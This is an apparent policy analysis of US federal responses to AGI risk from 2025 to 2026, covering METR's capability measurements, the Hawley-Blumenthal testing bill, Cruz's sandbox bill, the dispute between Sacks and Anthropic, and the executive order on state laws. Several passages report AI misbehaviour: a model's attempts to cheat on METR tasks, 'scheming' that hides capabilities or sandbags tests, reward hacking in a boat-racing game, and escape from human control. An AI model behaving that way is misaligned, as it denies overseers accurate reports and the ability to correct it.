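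Measurements in August 2025 contradicted claims that progress had slowed, but did not show that AGI was near. METR had also concluded that modest further improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let AI take over AI research, or copy itself and operate outside human control. In November, METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found a time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. It again called the risk low and the progress on trend. Krishnan could have cited this work to support a claim about the next few months.

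### The view from late 2026

By spring 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure the best models. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four times GPT-5's, and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, METR (2026) got about 11 hours if it counted the model's attempts at cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and it considered none of these estimates robust.

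In November METR published evidence on what Sacks had said was not happening, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that human researchers still ran the work and used AI mostly as an assistant. This was therefore not yet full recursive self-improvement.

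Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The benchmark index behind the estimate also favors tasks that a computer can score, so it may exaggerate the real gain.

Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

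Commentators drew opposite conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. He argued that AI could handle much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart implied, and that at an 80% success rate OpenAI's horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Naam's evidence is closer to ordinary work, while Mowshowitz's bears more directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development. They could both be right if AI helps researchers greatly with the work that is easy to check.

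Krishnan's claim holds up only in its narrowest form. Fifteen months after GPT-5, models still fell short of people at some kinds of intellectual work that matter for AGI, so anyone who had expected AGI by the summer of 2026 was probably wrong. But "proven wrong" implied that the question was settled, and after METR's findings at Anthropic it clearly was not. Sacks's argument was sounder because he limited it to the evidence available in August 2025 and said that the situation could change. His weakest claim, in hindsight, was that events were moving in the opposite direction from self-improvement.

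### How a disappointing product could slow a bill

In 2023 Altman had told senators that releasing models step by step gives people and institutions time to adjust. Transformer argued that this had worked, since GPT-4, o1 and o3 had each made it easier for policymakers to take AGI seriously. It warned that GPT-5 might undo some of that progress, and said its greatest concern was that people like Sacks would get a false sense of security.

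The simplest way this could happen is through attention. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so briefly, and then fades, though still largely unresolved. The cycle has five stages. At first only experts worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the problem can be solved. Next they learn what a solution would require, and from whom. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, bored or distracted by something newer. In the last stage the issue gets only occasional attention, though any agencies created at the peak of interest usually survive.

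The history of AI in Congress fits Downs's account fairly well, but the decline began before GPT-5, which might have hastened it. The alarm came in 2023, lobbyists were stressing the cost of licensing by the spring of 2024, and catastrophic risk hardly came up at the Senate hearing of May 2025. Downs was also writing about problems that people get tired of, whereas Sacks and Krishnan were saying that this one had turned out not to exist.

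In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams": problems that demand attention, policies that specialists have prepared, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the streams occasionally create a policy window, a brief opportunity to join them and get an idea onto the agenda. According to the Commons Library's summary of Kingdon, a window may close if, for example, a crisis passes, a key official leaves, or people don't settle on a single proposal.

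No policy window for an AGI law was open on August 6. The June hearing had given a few members a problem to talk about, but the AGI Safety Act had no text, and the White House had spent seven months removing rules. Disappointment with GPT-5 therefore did little to reduce the immediate chance of a law, though it could still have delayed the next window. The effect would also vary by who was promoting the idea. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates "visible" promoters, such as advocates and lobbyists, from "hidden" ones, such as analysts and academics. An advocate needs a reason to call a senator's office in a given week, and a bad product launch takes one away. An analyst can keep drafting proposals, which Kingdon's theory implies must be finished before a crisis comes.

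A disappointing product can also give people who already oppose a bill an excuse. A member who dislikes regulation, or doesn't want to annoy a donor, can say he is following the evidence and quote the White House's AI adviser. This would not change his vote, but it would make the vote easier to defend, and sponsors of a contested bill have to win over members who are looking for a reason to vote no.

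The last risk is to the reputation of those who gave the warning. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical forum post, points out that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their date for AGI from 2030 to 2033 within a year. The post accepts one postponement as reasonable but argues that repeated ones should make people rethink their forecasts from first principles. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who keep moving their dates, but not of people who said only that AGI might come soon enough to prepare for and who had promised nothing about GPT-5. Much of the hype came from OpenAI, the company selling GPT-5. Altman had both advertised his models and warned Congress about where they led, so a listener could easily conclude that the warnings had been advertising too.

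### Congress before and after

Both chambers were in their August recess when GPT-5 came out, so no committee could have reacted at once. That week, members commented on other issues. Josh Hawley announced an investigation of Meta after Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Marsha Blackburn and three Democrats also criticized the company. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had led the June hearing, objected to Trump's agreement to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. These issues would have competed with AGI for attention even if GPT-5 had been a great success.

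The main federal measures of the 119th Congress that dealt directly with AGI, superintelligence or loss of control fall on either side of the launch as follows:

| Period | Measures |
|---|---|
| January to August 6, 2025 | Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act (announced in June, no text); Rounds's AGI steering committee bill (July) |
| August 7 to December 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act (September); section 1535 of the defense bill (law in December) |
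| 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (July); FRONTIER Act (July); Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence |

There is no sign that such bills became less frequent after GPT-5. Members of Congress introduced one in the seven months before its release and one in the five months after. The later bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced within eight weeks of Sacks's post, was much more ambitious. The larger number in 2026 doesn't measure how people felt about GPT-5, because by then AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

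There are so few bills that one sponsor's schedule can change the result, and a full search of congressional records might add others. Hearings are even harder to count because their titles seldom mention AGI. A list of bills also omits any bill that a staff member stopped drafting in September because interest in the subject had faded.

Krishnamoorthi apparently never introduced the AGI Safety Act. Disappointment with GPT-5 is one possible reason, but he also belonged to the minority party, was running for the Senate, and had requirements that were hard to draft. Between July and December, Congress dropped AGI from the name of the steering committee in Rounds's bill. The term may have become embarrassing, but the committee kept its duty to prepare for AGI.

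It is unclear whether individual members of Congress cited GPT-5 as a reason to wait. Finding out would require searching floor speeches, hearing transcripts and members' posts from August 2025 onward, and interviewing staff about what members did not say in public.

GPT-5's effect on the White House is easier to see, though it mostly changed what officials said. After the release, Sacks and Krishnan treated the fear of imminent AGI as a mistake that events had exposed, but the administration had already settled its positions on testing, chip exports and state laws. According to Transformer, White House technology staff reportedly did not vet the August chip deal with Nvidia and AMD.

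Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan and left the White House that month, opposed giving the industry whatever it wanted. Asked about federal preemption of state AI laws, he said it would be "complete insanity" to give companies preemption and a liability shield merely for publishing some documents about their models and safety work.

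## September–December 2025: a bill to test for loss of control, and an order against state laws

Seven weeks after Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to assess how likely AI systems are to escape human control. The White House was more concerned with state regulation of AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up such regulation, Republican leaders tried and failed to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, and in December Trump targeted those laws with an executive order.

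### What a developer would have to hand over

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text on the U.S. Congress website. A company that bought such a model, or heavily retrained one, would have the same duties as its original developer. The energy secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if a congressional resolution approving it became law. This would keep the decision with Congress, but could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

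Each developer would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing program and, on request, give the secretary whatever he needed for it, which could include the model's code, training data, design details and weights. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they are enough to run a copy of the model. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, meaning it could not give anyone outside the company access, including by releasing the model for free download.

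The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged high enough to hurt even the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year that October, according to *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). That is about $19 million a day, so the minimum fine would take only around 5% of it. A company might pay that for a few weeks to release a model before its rivals, but it could not count on paying so little, because the bill sets no maximum.

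### What the department would test and report

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would run standardized, classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those expected in the real world. Outside assessors would also test models where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found. Mark Beall had asked the House committee for a similar classified program in June, and the bill specifies who would run it and whether companies must join.

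The testers would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a broad category that includes loss of control, weaponization and damage to the labor market. The bill defines loss of control so loosely that it covers a customer-service bot that answers in the wrong language. This does less harm than it would in a criminal statute, because the bill only asks the department to measure the risks, and no company would be fined over such a bot. But a single probability that combined that bot with a model that disables its own off switch would be almost useless to Congress, so the department would have to report them separately.

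The bill also counts "scheming behavior" as an adverse incident, defining it as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding a system's true capabilities. A model that hides its capabilities might deliberately do badly on the department's tests. Access to the weights would help testers, because they could retrain the model or study its inner workings instead of relying on its answers.

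The department would assess for Congress whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, which the bill defines as having all three of the characteristics described earlier. If that seemed likely, the department would also propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The definition affects this advice but puts no duty on companies.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing. The secretary would update it every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted to create a licensing body straight away, but this bill left licensing for the department to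 study.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors described their bill as a way to inform Congress. In Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), Hawley said that AI should not come before national security, civil liberties and the protection of workers, and Blumenthal cited threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned superintelligence in those statements, although their bill discusses it at length.

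Testing is a good answer to Ted Lieu, who had said in 2024 that he needed to know what the threat was before he could write a law. It would also have given Congress better evidence than product launches. Under the bill, a member who wanted to know in August 2025 whether GPT-5 had made AGI less urgent could have asked the Energy Department instead of relying on Sacks's post or a magazine review.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, liked the bill for other reasons. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and for creating a foundation the government could later build on. It also points out that the bill does nothing about superintelligence developed abroad and would not require companies to disclose anything before they train a model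 or use it internally.

The second gap is a little narrower than MIRI suggests. Developers would have to answer the secretary's requests even if they weren't planning a release, and the definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run. So the secretary could probably demand information about an unreleased model, at least once its training had passed 10²⁶ operations. But he would have to know that the model existed, and the company would have no duty to tell him. The ban on deployment also wouldn't stop a company from using such a model internally to design its successor, the danger Nathaniel Moran had raised in June.

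### Cost, delay and the wrong agency

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan and was now at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quoted him and said developers would need the department's approval before deployment.

The bill requires no such approval. It sets no pass mark, and a developer that had cooperated fully could legally release a model that failed every test. But the bill gives the department no deadline for finishing its tests and does not define "participate". A secretary who kept asking for more documents, or who ruled that a developer had not participated until testing ended, could hold up a release for months without refusing it. Ball was therefore right to worry that the department could block releases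 in practice, even though he was wrong about its formal power. A time limit on testing would have removed much of the problem.

The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025) of the bill, raised the related objection that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is in effect regulation, and was certain to become full regulation. That outcome is not certain, because it would take another act of Congress, though the bill does order the secretary to draft a plan for one.

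Reason's main concern was that companies would spend time and money on testing that they could otherwise spend on keeping America ahead in AI. The magazine also thought Hawley's fear of AI taking jobs was overblown, which was as close as it came to Sacks's argument about AGI. The cost to the government could also be a problem, because the bill provides no new money. Teams that can attack a model as skillfully as a hostile state are expensive, and an understaffed program would either test badly or keep developers waiting.

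The choice of the Energy Department is defensible. As Biometric Update notes, the department has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience of national security research. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they know how to keep secrets. But they have no special knowledge of civil liberties or competition, and the Commerce Department's CAISI was already testing models for several of the same dangers. The bill does not mention CAISI or explain how it and the Energy Department would divide the work. The bill also has no specific rules for protecting the weights, though each additional copy gives spies another chance to steal them.

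Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, said that testing before release was important but not enough. He wanted companies and users to report harmful incidents afterwards, as they do with medicines. The bill would have the department estimate how often AI systems might misbehave but would not require anyone to report incidents.

### Cruz's sandbox

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had introduced a very different bill nineteen days earlier. His *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that hindered an AI product. A "regulatory sandbox" is an arrangement for trying out products under relaxed rules. The White House science office, where Krishnan worked, would run the program.

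Take an invented company that wants AI to fly delivery drones beyond the sight of any human pilot, contrary to a Federal Aviation Administration rule. The process would go as follows:

- The company explains which rule it wants waived and why the benefits outweigh the risks. The science office forwards the application to the aviation agency within 14 days.
- The agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the science office presumes that it has no objection.
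- If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director of the science office, who has 60 days to decide and can overrule the agency.

The waiver would last two years. The company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years, and the director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had changed or the company had broken the waiver's terms. The company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and warn customers that the product was experimental. Anyone injured could still sue for damages. Each year the director would send Congress a list of regulations to amend or repeal, and members could bring those changes to a vote under faster procedures.

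Cruz said that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass", according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*. His announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, cited a sandbox in Utah and more than 50 countries that had used sandboxes for financial technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that Michael Kratsios, who as director would decide the appeals, told the committee that sandboxes give innovators clarity and certainty. Meta and other companies praised Cruz in the committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*.

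Sandboxes make sense where a rule assumes a human operator and a trial could show whether a machine would do better. But Cruz's version favors companies. An agency's missed deadline counts in the company's favor, and an office charged with promoting technology could overrule the agency that understands the danger. A waiver could also last a decade, which is long for an experiment. The bill's definition of economic damage covers only "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so it may not cover an AI adviser that loses a customer's savings.

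The sandbox would have changed little for frontier models at first, since there was no federal safety rule to waive. It would have mattered more if both bills had passed, because a company could then have asked Kratsios to waive the rules that the Energy Department wrote to run its program. The company would still have had to take part in the program, since that duty was set by statute and Cruz's waivers apply only to regulations.

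### Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"

In October, Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature". He also recalled an AI system that he and Dario Amodei had worked with at OpenAI in 2016. Its task was to race a boat in a video game, and it was rewarded for its score. It could earn points by hitting the same target over and over, so it went around in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

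The boat is a good example of a system that pursues the measure people gave it and misses their purpose. It only weakly supports Clark's further prediction that AI systems will one day consider how they would like to be designed, which he acknowledged none did yet. He had firmer evidence that AI was already improving "bits of the next AI", because AI systems were writing some of the code used to train their successors. His proposals were fairly mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, users' mental health and AI systems that misbehave.

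Sacks responded on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its own regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

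Clark called the attack "perplexing" because he thought Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) reports that Krishnan sided with Sacks and accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump.

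Amodei answered the charge on October 21. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei said he preferred a single federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

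The exemption seriously weakens Sacks's theory. A startup with revenue of $50 million would be exempt, while Anthropic, with revenue 14 times the cutoff, would have to comply. A company that wanted to burden small competitors with paperwork would be unlikely to ask the legislature to exempt them. Sacks's other claim is also hard to believe, because most of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, which legislators knew voters disliked without hearing it from Anthropic.

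His worry makes more sense as a prediction. A legislature can lower a threshold once a law exists, and investors may hesitate to fund a company that expects to grow past it. Krishnan was also right that a California rule can work as a national one, since a developer that publishes its protocols for California has published them for everyone. But that is a reason for Congress to write a federal rule, which Amodei said he wanted. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had approved the company's Claude app for government use. He was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture the following August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

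### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a movement, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. As evidence that the spending had changed opinion, he cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the $1 billion figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She found that much of their money came from a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

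A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, a view that leaders in both parties shared. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and that these fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

Adelstein's reply is more damaging. If the donors had paid for a campaign about rogue superintelligence and the public came away worried about homework and layoffs, the campaign did not work very well. The comparison with China also proves little, because donations from Moskovitz are only one of many differences between the two countries, including recent economic growth and press freedom. Sacks was right that a small number of rich people pay for much of the work on AI's extreme risks, and members of Congress should know that when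 an advocacy group visits. They should also know about the money on the other side, where technology investors had already promised more than $100 million to a super PAC that opposed strict AI rules.

### Preemption and the defense bill

That same month, Republican leaders tried to revive federal preemption of state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering adding it to the NDAA, the annual defense bill. On November 18, Trump urged Congress to pass one federal standard, either in that bill or separately.

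Unlike the budget bill that had carried the moratorium in the summer, the defense bill is not subject to the Byrd rule, so supporters would not need to disguise a ban on state laws as a condition on broadband money. But the defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and it usually passes the House with large numbers from both parties. Supporters of preemption therefore needed Democratic votes that they had not needed in June, and they had not won back the Republicans who opposed it then. Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene objected again, as did Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and dozens of state attorneys general.

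The leaders also never published a text for members to debate. Without one, nobody could tell whether states would lose only their rules on frontier models or also their laws on chatbots and children, or what federal protection they would get in return. Adding such a provision to a must-pass bill works best when few people care about it. By November too many people cared about this one, and they could threaten to hold up money and authority for the military until the leaders removed it. In early December Scalise conceded that the NDAA was not the best place for it. The version Trump signed on December 18 did not preempt state AI laws, although it included the committee that would prepare the Pentagon for AGI.

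### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed his own answer a week before the defense bill, on December 11. Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of 50 different regulatory regimes and promises to act against the most "onerous" state laws until Congress sets a national standard. It gives officials these tasks:

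| Official | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce secretary | List onerous state AI laws, and deny certain broadband money to states that have them | March 11, 2026 |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
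| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| Sacks and the president's science adviser | Draft a bill to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy | None |

The order requires the task force, the commerce secretary and both chairmen to consult Sacks, under his title of special advisor for AI and crypto. Other federal agencies must also consult him about whether to withhold discretionary grants from states with laws that conflict with the policy. Sacks, a part-time adviser with interests in hundreds of technology companies, still could not sue a state or cancel a grant, but he now had a formal say in which state laws the government targeted and would help write the bill to replace them.

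The broadband condition applies to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has paid to build its networks. Commerce officials had estimated these savings at around $20 billion nationally. A hypothetical state entitled to 4% of that could lose $800 million, compared with $20 million under Cruz's narrowest version in June. If the courts allowed it, the order could therefore have put much more pressure on states than the provision that 99 senators had voted to remove.

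The order's exceptions apply only to the bill that Sacks was to help draft. That bill must not preempt state laws on child safety, most laws on data centers and computing infrastructure, or rules for a state's own use of AI. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the commerce secretary could still put one on his list. The order also says that a national framework should respect copyright, which might have pleased Marsha Blackburn, but the exceptions don't cover state laws protecting artists or laws about catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary must also look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, a category that the administration could try to apply to safety reporting.

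### The legal argument

The task force would challenge state laws that are "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Justice Department can already sue over such laws. The order itself goes further and directs the task force to challenge laws "inconsistent with" Trump's policy of minimal burdens. But a burdensome state law can be legal, and a judge would still ask which federal statute or part of the Constitution it violates.

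The administration's first argument is that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. This argument suits AI models because a developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how pigs must be raised if their pork is sold there, even though nearly all the farmers were in other states. That ruling gives states a strong defense if their AI laws treat local and outside companies alike.

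The First Amendment is probably a stronger basis for a challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. An AI company could argue that a state is likewise forcing it to speak about a disputed subject. The state would reply that publishing a testing procedure is more like listing the ingredients on a package.

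The FTC's part depends on the idea that some states force AI models to deceive people. The order cites Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it says may make models produce false results. If a developer adjusted a tool for ranking job applicants because it kept placing older people at the bottom, the administration could say that the law had made the tool less truthful, though the original ranking was only a prediction about who would do well and may have been wrong. An FTC policy statement also cannot by itself override a state law. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, so the FCC would have to explain why that includes AI models.

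On broadband money, the administration can point out that the order applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and that agencies often attach conditions to grants. The Supreme Court has let Congress use highway money to push states into raising the drinking age. But Congress had written that condition into law, while it had put nothing about AI into the law that created BEAD. In July the Senate had also removed a provision that would have tied broadband money to state AI laws. The removal makes it harder to argue that Congress had already given the president that power, though it did not prohibit such a condition.

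## January–June 2026: where members stood, and new White House oversight of AI models

Trump's December order told Sacks to help prepare a recommendation to Congress for overriding state AI laws, but only Congress could enact it. In the first half of 2026, two people tried to find out what members of Congress thought about AI, and one saw no divide between the parties while the other saw a wide one. In the same period, Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the White House asked AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. The White House had spent the previous year removing rules for those developers.

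### Two surveys of Congress

The January survey cost a few hundred dollars because AI models did the searching and scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried that AI could threaten humanity, and how much they saw AI as a contest with China. The researcher plotted these scores against ratings of how liberal or conservative each member was.

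About 20 members, under 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously. The plot showed no obvious party divide, and the list of names is also evenly split, with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. Claude found no substantial quotes from another 151 members, so the plots omit more than a quarter of Congress.

The survey cannot distinguish members who worry about AGI but have never mentioned it in public from those who have never thought about it. The researcher called the scores noisy and checked only some of them by hand. The standard for joining the list was also low in places, and a stricter one would have left fewer than 20 members. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, qualified by saying that AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, a view many people hold without expecting AGI. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, qualified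 because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI.

In June NOTUS published a survey of members' views on AI by Anusha Mathur, one of its editors. She read through members' statements and bills herself and found enough to label 256 members "critical", "positive" or "mixed", though her party totals add up to 255. She emailed every member to ask whether she had it right. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and she changed some of her labels. In the final version, nearly 70% of Republicans were positive about AI and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

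Mathur had originally labeled a dozen more Democrats critical, but her emails prompted anxious press aides to tell her that their bosses' views were more nuanced, and she changed the labels. Under the original labels, nearly 70% of Democrats would have been critical. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had said in April that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress ignored the challenges of AI. After Mathur wrote to him, he sent a statement that began with AI's "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its boss listed as more positive. The survey therefore partly measures how members wanted to look in an election year when AI companies were spending heavily.

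A single scale also works badly for members who like one AI policy and dislike another. Mathur counted support for the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state AI laws, as criticism of AI. She counted as approval an article in which Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, favored faster permits for AI infrastructure, but a member could consistently support both policies.

The two surveys can both be right because they covered different questions. Members can agree that AGI might arrive and still disagree about how far Washington should restrain companies, which the parties were arguing about long before ChatGPT. Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, and Sanders are both on the January list. Crawford thinks the AI race with China is moving much faster than many people realize, and he wants to win it. Sanders thinks the fear of AI running the world is less outrageous than it once seemed, and he has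 sponsored a moratorium on AI data centers.

The January survey also shows signs of the divide that NOTUS found. Its creator described nine of the ten Democrats on the list as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans, one of them only "maybe". The other six Republicans were mainly concerned about China. A bill can therefore have sponsors from both parties who agree that AGI is coming and still fall far short of 60 votes in the Senate. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".

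### Five members who take AGI seriously

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, applied neural networks to particle physics at Fermilab in the 1990s. He has become much more worried about AI over the past five years because he thinks its development resembles evolution, which has produced many organisms that survive by deception. The comparison makes sense where training rewards a model for passing a test, since a model that passes by deception gets the same reward as one that does the task.

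Don Beyer, who is in his seventies, is studying for a master's degree in machine learning. He argues that if serious scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worry about the end of humanity, Congress cannot ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance. With a world population of about eight billion, that chance amounts to about eight million expected deaths, which supports his argument. A weak GPT-5 does not refute it, because it might lower the odds but could hardly reduce them to zero. However, the argument does not help Congress choose a law.

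Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree from Stanford, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". In 2024 he wanted to know what the threat was before he wrote a law. By July 2025 he was talking about an "era of AI agents", which suggests one such threat, since software that acts by itself can do damage without a person directing each step.

Brad Sherman often says that the last time a more intelligent species appeared, it was our own ancestors, and it went badly for the Neanderthals. The comparison leaves out that people are building AI, so they have the chance to test it or stop building it, which the Neanderthals never had with our ancestors.

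Nathaniel Moran, the only Republican of the five, wants the government to invest in interpretability and in ways to control AI systems that do AI research. He notes that Trump's Action Plan identified both fields. This lets him present safety research as the president's own policy, which is much easier for a Republican than opposing the White House. Like most of his party, he also often talks about China.

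The January survey highlights that Foster, Beyer and Lieu, three of the members most concerned about safety, all had technical backgrounds. Three people are too few to show that technical knowledge causes concern, and people who are already concerned are more likely to take a machine learning course.

### The March framework

On March 20 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legislative recommendations that Trump's December order had called for. The framework is three pages long and contains no bill text. Sacks summarized its subjects as the "5 Cs" of child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026).

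The White House did not mention AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk in the framework. The closest it came was asking Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough "technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and plans for dealing with any concerns. This recommendation is in the section on communities, between one on scams against the elderly and one on grants for small businesses. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later said the agencies needed "the expertise and the skills" to evaluate models. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, complains that the framework lumps cyber and biological threats together.

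Hiring people who understand the models is a sensible first step, because an agency has to recognize a danger before it can respond to it. But the White House did not propose any power to act on their findings. It asked Congress not to create a new body to make rules for AI and to rely instead on existing regulators, each with its own sector. It also wanted to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy.

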